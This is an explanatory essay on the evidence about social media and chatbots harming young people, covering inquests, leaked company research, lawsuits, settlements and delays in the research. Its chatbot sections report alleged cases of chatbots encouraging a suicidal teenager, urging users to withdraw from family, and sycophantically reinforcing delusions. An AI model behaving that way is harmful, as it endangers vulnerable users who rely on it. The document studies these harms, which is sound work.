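Surveys and experiments estimate averages over many people, and a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few. Coroners and courts examine one person at a time, and they can order companies to hand over records that researchers never see. Nearly all the evidence from inquests and court cases concerns social media and chatbots rather than phones themselves.

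### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. Her inquest did not end until September 2022, almost five years later, partly because it took so long to get records from the companies whose platforms she had used.

The coroner Andrew Walker sent his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022) to the government and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. It describes a girl who was doing well at school before she became depressed. Algorithms then gave her "binge periods" of images, videos and text about self-harm and suicide, including material she had not asked for. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. In the last six months of her life, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression.

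The coroner concluded that this material had probably contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". That is a low legal threshold. The posts could meet it without being the main cause, and even if she would have died without them. She was already ill, and depressed people may look for posts about depression, which leads an algorithm to recommend more of them. Nobody can fully separate the effects of the illness from those of the feed in a single case.

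The inquest showed what Molly had been looking at, which surveys that count hours of use can't show. Walker recommended age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and an independent regulator. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later, though it had started work on the bill before the inquest ended.

### "One in three teen girls"

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and US authorities. That September, The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." This finding, based on fewer than 150 girls, became probably the best-known evidence against Instagram.

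Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, which the company released two weeks after the article, explains the method. Researchers asked Instagram users whether they had experienced various problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions chosen at random from a longer list. People who said yes to at least one then answered more questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no impact. The slide's "one in three" was a third of the teenage girls, across six countries, who had already said that they had problems with body image, not a third of all teenage girls.

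Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's public reply, gave the other answers. Of these girls, 22% said Instagram had made their body image issues better and 45.5% said it had made no difference, which leaves 32.5% who said worse. Even if 150 girls had answered and Facebook had chosen them at random, the gap between "worse" and "better" would have been uncertain:

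gap = 32.5 − 22 = 10.5 percentage points

margin of error = 1.96 × √((0.325 + 0.22 − 0.105²) ÷ 150) = 0.117, or about 12 points

The survey therefore can't establish that more of these girls felt worse than felt better. The sample also was not random, which adds an error that nobody can calculate.

The question was also very hard to answer, because a girl would have to know how she would have felt without Instagram. Anyone who trusts the girls' answers about body image should also trust their answers about loneliness. Among those affected by loneliness, 51% said Instagram had eased it and 13% said Instagram had worsened it. On 11 of the 12 issues, more of the affected girls reported help than harm, which critics seldom mention. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), by Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch, repeats the "one in three" figure without explaining that the sample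 included only girls with body image problems.

A less famous survey from the same leak is better evidence. In February 2021 Facebook asked 50,590 people in ten countries how often they compared their appearance with others', according to Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens*. Among teenage girls, 48% said they did this often or always on Instagram, and 37% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their looks. These are still the girls' own explanations of their feelings. But the sample was far larger and included girls without body image problems, and the result fits experiments in which retouched photographs made girls less satisfied with their bodies.

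Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes a later internal Meta study of teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. About 10.5% of what they saw displayed or judged bodies, or concerned disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The posts may have made these teenagers feel worse, or the teenagers may have lingered on such posts because they already felt bad. Meta could find out by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users, which outside researchers can't do without its help.

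### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment called Project Mercury to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. People who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result.

The public learned of it in November 2025, when lawyers for US school districts quoted internal Meta documents in a court filing, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports. One employee had worried that staying silent would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

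Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could stop people's expectations from affecting the results, and that they could not. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes his explanation that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, which in his view shows nothing about Facebook itself.

This is a real weakness, and most deactivation experiments share it. But it is a better reason to design another study than to give up, and a poor reason to withhold the result from researchers who could have judged it for themselves. One of Meta's researchers insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. It is hard to say who was right, because press accounts of the filing omit the number of participants and the size of the effects, and the underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared.

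The claim that Meta buried the evidence also needs some qualification. Meta employees worked on the 2020 trial of leaving Facebook and Instagram, which was published, and Allcott and colleagues had already reported small benefits from leaving Facebook. Mercury would have added to this evidence, particularly on loneliness. In court, it matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew.

The lawsuits have also revealed what employees said to each other. A Meta researcher wrote that Instagram "is a drug", and a senior data scientist compared its unpredictable rewards to slot machines, as Harris had done at Google in 2013. These remarks are good evidence that people inside the company worried about addiction, but much weaker evidence that they were right to worry, because employees can be wrong and lawyers choose the most damaging quotations.

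Company figures also mislead when people apply them to the wrong group. In one internal survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. After Babel converts this into about 5.7 million American adolescents a week, which would require 44 million users in that age group. The United States has only about 13 million people of those ages, so even if all of them used Instagram, the total would be about 1.7 million, which is still alarming.

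### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, in a case about child predators. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the Los Angeles verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products.

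Kaley said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, constantly compared herself with others and went to the school bathroom to check her likes. US law largely protects companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers blamed design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters. The companies pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home, and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

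The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her suffering. In California, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause. At least nine of the twelve jurors must find the claim more likely true than not.

A scientist would have trouble answering the same question about one person, even with perfect knowledge of the average effect. Suppose heavy use really does double the risk of depression. Then half of the depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway:

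share of cases due to heavy use = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 50%

No study can show which people are in that half. The British figures of 38% and 12% would make the share 68%, but only if heavy use caused the whole gap. Jurors try to do better by hearing about the particular person's family, habits and medical history. They can also count harm that the formula leaves out, such as heavy use making an existing depression worse. But nobody can check their answer against how Kaley's childhood would have gone without Instagram.

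The verdict also provides no estimate of how common such harm is. Kaley's case was a test for about 2,000 similar ones, and courts don't choose test cases by randomly sampling users. If social media had seriously harmed one in every 1,000 of 20 million teenagers, lowering the well-being of each by 1 SD, 20,000 people would have strong cases. But average well-being across all 20 million would fall by only 0.001 SD, far too little for any of the experiments to detect. A large verdict is therefore compatible with a tiny average effect. Nor would a verdict for the companies have shown that their products were safe.

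Neither case is over. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google said it would appeal too. In New Mexico, a judge later ruled that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Appeals courts mainly review questions of law, so a court might reverse the Los Angeles verdict because of platforms' legal protections, without deciding whether Instagram harmed Kaley.

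### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled the largest case before a jury could decide it. The federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories and the District of Columbia. New Mexico and Florida did not join. The usually cited total of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

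Rao (2026), in *Meta will pay $18 billion for teen safety*, describes the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- no feed, Stories or short videos between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours
- a ban on "extreme makeup filters"
- the option to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed

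Teenagers can still send their friends direct messages at any time, so the limits mostly affect scrolling. Meta also agreed to stop showing young users how many likes a post has. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) uses the leaked documents to examine Facebook's test of hidden like counts years earlier. The company's researchers found no change in users' overall well-being, so this measure may not help much.

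Meta will pay $12.7 billion over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube making matching payments and adopting similar measures, including a one-hour daily limit for teenagers. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in its rivals facing the same limits, but the 2020 trial supports the argument, since people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps.

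The guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the average annual payment equals a little over two days of revenue. The limits on teenagers' use may cost the company more, because they reduce the time it has to show them adverts.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and its willingness to pay is weak evidence that it did any. Cobb (2026), in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, reports an estimate that the case could have cost up to $1.4 trillion. A company that saw even a 1.3% chance of losing that much would save money on average by paying $18 billion. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it, and it leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals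 and school districts unresolved.

### Deaths and delusions involving chatbots

Families began to sue AI companies while the social media cases were still waiting for trial. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She blamed his death on an intense relationship with the chatbot that she said was emotionally and sexually abusive. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it along with several similar cases, so no jury decided what had caused his death.

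Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide before he used it. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict or settlement.

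OpenAI's defence resembles Meta's in Los Angeles, where Meta pointed to troubles that came before the technology. But the evidence differs, because a chatbot keeps a written record of the whole exchange. Adam's father found the conversations on his son's phone, whereas it took years to establish what Molly Russell had seen. A court can read exactly what the chatbot told someone in danger, but the transcript may contain both warnings and encouragement, and it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

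Doctors and journalists have also described people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Ms Ramos, collected many such stories. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe he lived in a simulated world, and followed a chatbot's advice to see little of his friends and family. A woman with a severe mental illness stopped trusting her diagnosis after ChatGPT told her it was wrong. Frances and Ramos call their evidence anecdotal. They searched for phrases such as "chatbot adverse events", which would not find people whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion. Some of their examples also come from testers who were pretending to be ill.

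In a clinical case report, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had told her she was not crazy. But she was also taking prescription stimulants and had gone a long time without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The most likely mechanism is sycophancy, which may lead a chatbot to build on a belief that a friend would question.

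In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians rarely ask about chatbots or write down the answer. A search like this is still more useful than another collection of news stories, because we know how many patients it covered.

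### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) covered a far larger group. It estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the company's figure at the time.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
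| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI counted people who showed possible signs of illness, whatever they were asking for.

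OpenAI warns that its detection system makes mistakes, and even small error rates can distort estimates of rare conditions. Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system finds 400 of them but wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 300 people. It would report 700 cases, or 0.07% of users, and 43% of those cases would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones. If the system missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, the estimate would be too low.

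Even a perfect count could not show that ChatGPT causes distress, because some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal in a given week. The question is whether users are in trouble more often than similar people who don't use it. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Converting this into a weekly rate depends on how long the planning lasts:

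weekly rate = yearly rate × weeks of planning ÷ 52

If it lasts one week, the rate is 0.03%, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is more than five times as high. If it lasts six weeks, the rate is 0.16%, about the same as OpenAI's figure. The comparison is also flawed because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and are younger than the average adult, and because many people planning suicide would never mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with ChatGPT making people more suicidal, less suicidal or neither.

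It does show how many people a bad answer could reach. OpenAI says an updated model's responses fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often than before. On deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the model met those standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. This is good progress if the standards are right, but the clinicians who judged the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests measure only what the model writes, and nobody has reported whether users were safer afterwards.

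### Eleven years and three years

In January 2022, Tammy Rodriguez sued Meta and Snap over the suicide of her 11-year-old daughter, in one of the first cases of its kind. The table compares timing for social media, counted from Instagram's launch in October 2010, with timing for AI, counted from ChatGPT's launch.

| | Social media | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early lawsuit over a child's suicide | January 2022, 11 years | October 2024, 2 years |
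| Company figures on users' distress become public | September 2021, 11 years | October 2025, 3 years |
| First jury verdict on harm to a young user | March 2026, 15 years | none yet, it seems |

AI is well ahead on the first two events, and OpenAI published its figures itself, whereas Facebook's were leaked. But the two companies' figures measure different things. Facebook asked people whether Instagram had made their problems worse, and Mercury tested what happened when people left Facebook. OpenAI's weekly estimates only count people in distress. The closest equivalent to Mercury that OpenAI has published is its joint trial with MIT, in which every group had a chatbot.

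Settlements may delay what the public learns about AI. Mercury became public because lawyers in the social media lawsuits obtained internal documents and quoted them in court. Garcia's case was settled before trial, so any internal research that Character.AI or Google did on young users' attachment may stay private. TikTok and Snap also settled with Kaley, for undisclosed sums, and the documents that have emerged about them so far are less detailed than those about Meta.

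Outsiders also can't tell whether the same people appear in OpenAI's estimates week after week, how old they are, or whether they were already unwell when they started using ChatGPT. The company could answer some of this without publishing anyone's conversations. It could report the rates by age and length of use. It could also release its next, less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users first, and check whether signs of delusion became rarer among them than among other users.

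## Why agreement about phones took so long, and whether AI research is faster

Meta has agreed to pay US states billions of dollars over social media's effects on young people, but researchers still disagree about how large those effects are. For the 2026 World Happiness Report, the editors asked two leading critics of social media, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, to set out their case, then invited other researchers to contribute chapters on the same issues. The dispute is more about social media than phones.

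### Unsafe for a child or harmful to a generation

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, distinguish two questions. The product safety question is whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents who use it in the ordinary way. The historical trends question is whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the later rise in depression and anxiety among young people in many Western countries. The answers can differ. For example, an unfenced swimming pool is dangerous to toddlers even if pools did not contribute to a national rise in child deaths.

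Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is unsafe, based on seven lines of evidence:

1. surveys of young people
2. surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
3. company documents and statements by insiders
4. cross-sectional studies
5. longitudinal studies
6. experiments in which people cut down
7. natural experiments

In a survey Haidt and Rausch conducted with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never been invented, but only 15% wished the same of YouTube. Haidt and Rausch overstate the combined strength of their seven lines of evidence by calling them independent. A teenager, a parent and a teacher may give the same answer because they have read the same alarming articles. Doctors have also testified against earlier media, including radio dramas and comic books.

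They ask readers to judge safety as a jury would in a civil case, by deciding which answer is more likely. They choose this standard because they think one mistake would do far more harm than the other. If social media is safe and governments restrict it anyway, children have to wait until 16 for an account, but if it is dangerous and governments do nothing, millions of children suffer. Critics think this understates the harm of a needless restriction, because some teenagers depend on friends they can only reach online.

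Haidt and Rausch also argue that researchers miss harm when they combine unlike things. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found almost no correlation between social media use and overall well-being (0.01), but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.09 SD from cutting down, which he could not distinguish from zero. When other researchers split his data by the length of the break, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.18 SD, and longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.16 SD. Something like withdrawal in the first few days could explain this. But people who split studies after seeing the results can often find a split that supports their view, so a trial designed to test the idea would be better evidence.

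On the historical question, their argument is that harm to enough individuals amounts to a change in the population. By their count, social media probably harms more than ten million American adolescents a year, through lost sleep, bullying, sexual blackmail and compulsive use, among other things. They also estimate its effect on depression, using a meta-analysis in which cutting down improved well-being by 0.22 SD on average. On a common questionnaire, the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve:

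before cutting down: (41 − 51) ÷ 7 = −1.43 SD, which puts 7.7% of people below 41

after a gain of 0.22 SD: −1.43 − 0.22 = −1.65 SD, which puts 5.0% below 41

Depression would fall by about a third, but this result depends heavily on the 0.22 SD gain. With the 0.060 SD gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial, the share of people with depression would fall only to 6.8%, a drop of about a ninth. Both estimates assume that the unhappiest people gain as much as everyone else.

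A count of the teenagers harmed by social media also can't show how much the national rate of depression rose, because the rate reflects benefits as well as harms. Haidt and Rausch argue that benefits to some users don't make a product safe, and point out that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol. That is a fair test of safety, but it doesn't measure the change in the rate. If social media made 3 teenagers in every 100 depressed and kept 2 others from becoming depressed, it would be dangerous for the 3, but the rate would rise by only 1 percentage point.

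### Three expert reports with four articles in common

The same World Happiness Report includes *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), which is much more cautious. Andrew Przybylski is one of the Oxford researchers who found that technology explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. He and Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz examined how three American bodies had turned research on social media into advice in 2023 and 2024, rather than rebutting Haidt and Rausch point by point.

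| Body | Journal articles cited | Conclusion about social media |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | 77 | Neither good nor bad for young people in itself |
| US Surgeon General | 64 | Too little evidence that it is safe enough for children |
| National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine | 527 | Research does not show that it changes adolescents' health across the population |

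Together, these bodies cited 617 different articles. Only four appeared in all three reference lists, which is less than 1%, and another 20 appeared in two. The percentage is low partly because the Surgeon General cited only 64 articles, which is the most that all three lists could have shared. But four out of 64 is still only 6%, which is very low for experts who reviewed the same subject within 18 months of each other.

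The different reading lists don't seem to explain the different conclusions, because the lists contained similar kinds of research. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media, only 59 used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect. The bodies differed more in how they handled the evidence. The psychological association said endless scrolling is particularly risky for young people, and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. The National Academies more often reported findings that complicated their own position.

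The National Academies and the Surgeon General also disagree less than they appear to. The National Academies said that research had not shown harm to the population, and the Surgeon General said that it had not shown safety. Both statements can be true when the evidence is weak. They disagree mainly about what to do until the evidence improves, and more correlational studies wouldn't settle that.

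The American government has since widened its concern. The *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use*, from May 2026, also covers gaming and online gambling. A government health website lists it as a "non-systematic review", which usually means a review with no fixed procedure for finding and judging studies.

### What trials of individuals can miss

Haidt and Rausch suspect that the effects on whole groups are much larger than the effects on individuals. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains why experiments might miss these group effects. Its clearest example is from an American election, when Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among these users and another 280,000 among their friends. Researchers who looked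 only at the users themselves would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

Another problem is hysteresis, which means that removing a cause doesn't necessarily undo its effect. Someone who learned Spanish on an app over three years will still speak it after a week without the app, which doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one affected users' political opinions, but switching the other way had no detectable effect. A teenager who became depressed over several years on Instagram might likewise not recover in a month without it.

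Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to make most trials underestimate the effects of social media. That is plausible, but trials would then underestimate benefits too, such as higher voter turnout, which most people would welcome. The size of the error is also uncertain. Facebook's measured effect on mental health was larger across whole colleges than for individuals who left the platform, but the gap was much smaller than in the voting example.

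They still want researchers to run trials, but alongside methods that have different weaknesses. They also recommend assigning whole networks of friends to the same group, as technology companies have long done when testing their own features.

### Six causes of delay

Some of the delay was unavoidable because some harms build slowly. Researchers such as the Melbourne team had to wait for children to grow up. A short trial can end before an effect appears. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants for two weeks, they found no significant difference in how competent or independent the trial's two groups felt at the end. Two weeks later, those who had given up AI for longer scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both measures. Nearly a third of the participants did not answer that survey, so the finding needs confirmation.

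Products also change while researchers study them. Meta's research with academics on the 2020 election included the trial in which people left Facebook and Instagram. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during this research. Journal editors and reviewers did not know about these measures, so they couldn't take into account that the platforms had less harmful content than usual.

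Companies hold most of the data. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. After writing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track how posts spread.

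Research funding tends to come after people become alarmed. In 2018, when 95% of American teenagers already had access to a smartphone, US senators introduced a bill to support federal research on technology and children. Congress passed it in December 2022, fifteen years after the iPhone went on sale.

Industry can also influence what researchers study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in leading journals. They found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, through funding, employment or joint research. Only 20% of the articles revealed a tie to readers. A tie doesn't make a finding wrong, and ties were no more common in research on mental health than in the field as a whole. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation,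 and rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but it could also arise because some topics require more help from a company than others.

The last cause of the delay was the demand for proof of harm before anyone tested a remedy. The National Academies cautioned against broad restrictions because research had not shown harm to the whole population. But a school district could have randomly chosen some schools in 2012 to collect pupils' phones each morning, without first settling whether phones cause depression. Within a few years it would have known whether the rule helped. The large American study of phone pouches did not come out until 2026.

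### Orben and Matias's cycle

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that the system for studying technology is failing. They begin with the inquest into Molly Russell's death, where a psychiatrist reported losing sleep for weeks after reviewing what she had seen online. The coroner reached a conclusion about one girl while scientists were still debating whether such platforms do harm. A University of Cambridge summary of the paper describes how several causes of delay reinforce one another:

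1. Companies release a product to millions of people and spend too little on studying its safety.
2. The work falls to independent scientists, who have far less money and can't get the data they need.
3. Good causal evidence therefore doesn't arrive in time, and the product may have changed before the research is finished.
4. Governments find it harder to regulate without that evidence, and companies use its absence to resist new rules.
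5. Companies that face no rules have little reason to spend more on safety research, so the cycle continues.

J. Nathan Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to spend substantial money on safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund. This would keep the cycle going.

In this cycle, the companies' incentives cause the delay, so it could continue even if the public stayed worried about the same product for decades. By contrast, the cycle of panics that Amy Orben described in 2020 depends on the public moving on to a newer technology.

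The cycle can still be broken at several points. Meta helped run the 2020 trial, which is among the best evidence. American lawsuits forced the company to hand over internal documents, and Australia set an age limit before scientists agreed that one was necessary. The cycle therefore explains late evidence better than late laws, since politicians can act on weak evidence when enough voters are worried. Orben and Matias want people to test remedies while research on the harm continues.

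### From launch to the first substantial study

We can compare the delays for social media and AI by how long each kind of evidence took to appear. All but three of the studies needed for this are familiar.

In 2019 Taylor Heffer and colleagues published a longitudinal study of about 600 Canadian adolescents and 1,100 students. They found that social media use did not predict later depressive symptoms, but the symptoms predicted heavier use among adolescent girls. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika.

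In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) ran a natural experiment using browsing records from 2021 to 2024. The records covered more than 200,000 US households, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*. The researchers used households' browsing before ChatGPT's release to estimate which were most likely to adopt it. Adoption substantially increased leisure browsing at home and left time on productive online tasks unchanged. Time saved by a chatbot may therefore go to other screen activities, but browsing records can't show whether people also saw more of their friends.

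The table shows how many calendar years after launch each study came out. The starting points are Facebook's launch in 2004 for social media, the iPhone's in 2007 for phones and ChatGPT's in 2022 for AI.

| Kind of evidence | Social media or phones | Years | Generative AI | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional study | Kelly and colleagues, 2019 | 15 | Maples and colleagues, 2024 | 2 |
| Longitudinal study | Heffer and colleagues, 2019 | 15 | Folk and Dunn, 2026 | 4 |
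| Experiment on thinking or learning | Ward and colleagues, 2017 (phones) | 10 | Bastani and colleagues, 2024 | 2 |
| Deactivation experiment | Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020 | 16 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 4 |
| Natural experiment | Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | 18 | Blank and colleagues, 2026 (browsing, not mental health) | 4 |

For deactivation, the first large Facebook experiment ran in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2020. The AI experiment ran in the summer of 2026 and came out that November:

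Facebook: 2018 − 2004 = 14 years to the experiment, and 2020 − 2004 = 16 years to publication

ChatGPT: 2026 − 2022 = 4 years to both

AI research was about four times as fast by this measure. It was also faster if we count from when half of US adults used the technology. By Pew's count, social media reached that point in 2011, seven years before the Facebook experiment. Chatbots reached it in about February 2026, a few months before the AI experiment.

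Choosing the first substantial study takes some judgement. Twenge was already using large school surveys in 2017, and counting that work would cut the first row for social media from 15 years to 13. A Danish trial of leaving Facebook appeared in 2016, but it lasted only a week. No reasonable choice of study would close the gap in the table, though the starting date for AI matters more. Replika came out in 2017, and Maples's team surveyed its users in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Starting from Replika's launch would lengthen the first row for AI from 2 years to 7.

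The natural experiments are the least comparable. For mental health, the AI entry in that row should still be empty.

### Which causes of delay have weakened

AI researchers such as Zhao and colleagues started with methods that social media researchers had spent years developing. The public also became worried sooner, which probably helps researchers get funding.

Independent researchers can study a chatbot more easily than a social media feed. For much of the past decade, social media companies gave them no tools for testing recommendation systems directly, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues' paper on industry influence. Anyone can send the same question to several chatbots and compare the answers, as Cheng's team did when it measured sycophancy in 11 models. When a company publishes its model, researchers can also modify it. Kirk's team made Meta's Llama warmer or colder and measured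 how people responded, which nobody outside Meta could do with Instagram's feed.

Access to data on users has improved less. In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of how people use ChatGPT, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage* describes as the first with direct access to the company's internal data. The Harvard economist David Deming, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) that people's habits were "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected. The study classified more than 1.1 million conversations, and only 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This is useful for deciding what to study, but data on what people ask a chatbot don't show how they are doing a year later.

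Outside researchers may also find private conversations with chatbots harder to study than social media. They could often collect public posts without a company's help, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Researchers can ask users to share their records, as Zhao's team did, but only about half of that team's participants shared them, and those who refuse may have the most to hide.

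The biggest new problem is how quickly companies replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. At that rate, a ten-year study of children would outlast five successive models. Bastani's team ran its school experiment with GPT-4 in 2023, first reported the results in 2024 and published them in a journal in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI had released GPT-5.

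Instagram also changed constantly, but it kept its name, so people could forget how different the app of 2012 was from the app of 2022. Such changes make a study outdated only if they affect the part of the product that causes the harm. If several generations of chatbots flatter their users, a study of flattery stays relevant after the model it tested has gone. Researchers can therefore make their findings last longer by testing a feature, such as warmth or flattery, at several strengths instead of testing a brand. This won't help with an effect that nobody has thought to test.

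Industry influence is harder to compare, because Bak-Coleman's team counted ties only in research on social media. Some of the best early studies of AI involve the companies that make it, including OpenAI's trial with MIT and Anthropic's experiment on programmers. Both reported some unflattering results, which is encouraging, but the public can't see any results the companies chose not to publish. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after the company objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

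Better research methods can't shorten the time it takes children to grow up. A child who was ten when ChatGPT came out is now fourteen, so nobody can yet know how growing up with chatbots from the age of five affects a person. For harms that build over years, the short delays in the table may give false reassurance, because an early study that finds little harm might have been done too soon.

### Mistakes that AI research may repeat

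Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that persistent shortcomings in research led people to misunderstand the harms of social media. They want researchers to correct those shortcomings before large numbers of studies on children and AI appear. Przybylski is a co-author. Haidt would probably describe the misunderstanding differently, as a failure to see how serious the harm was, but both sides object when researchers treat different things as one.

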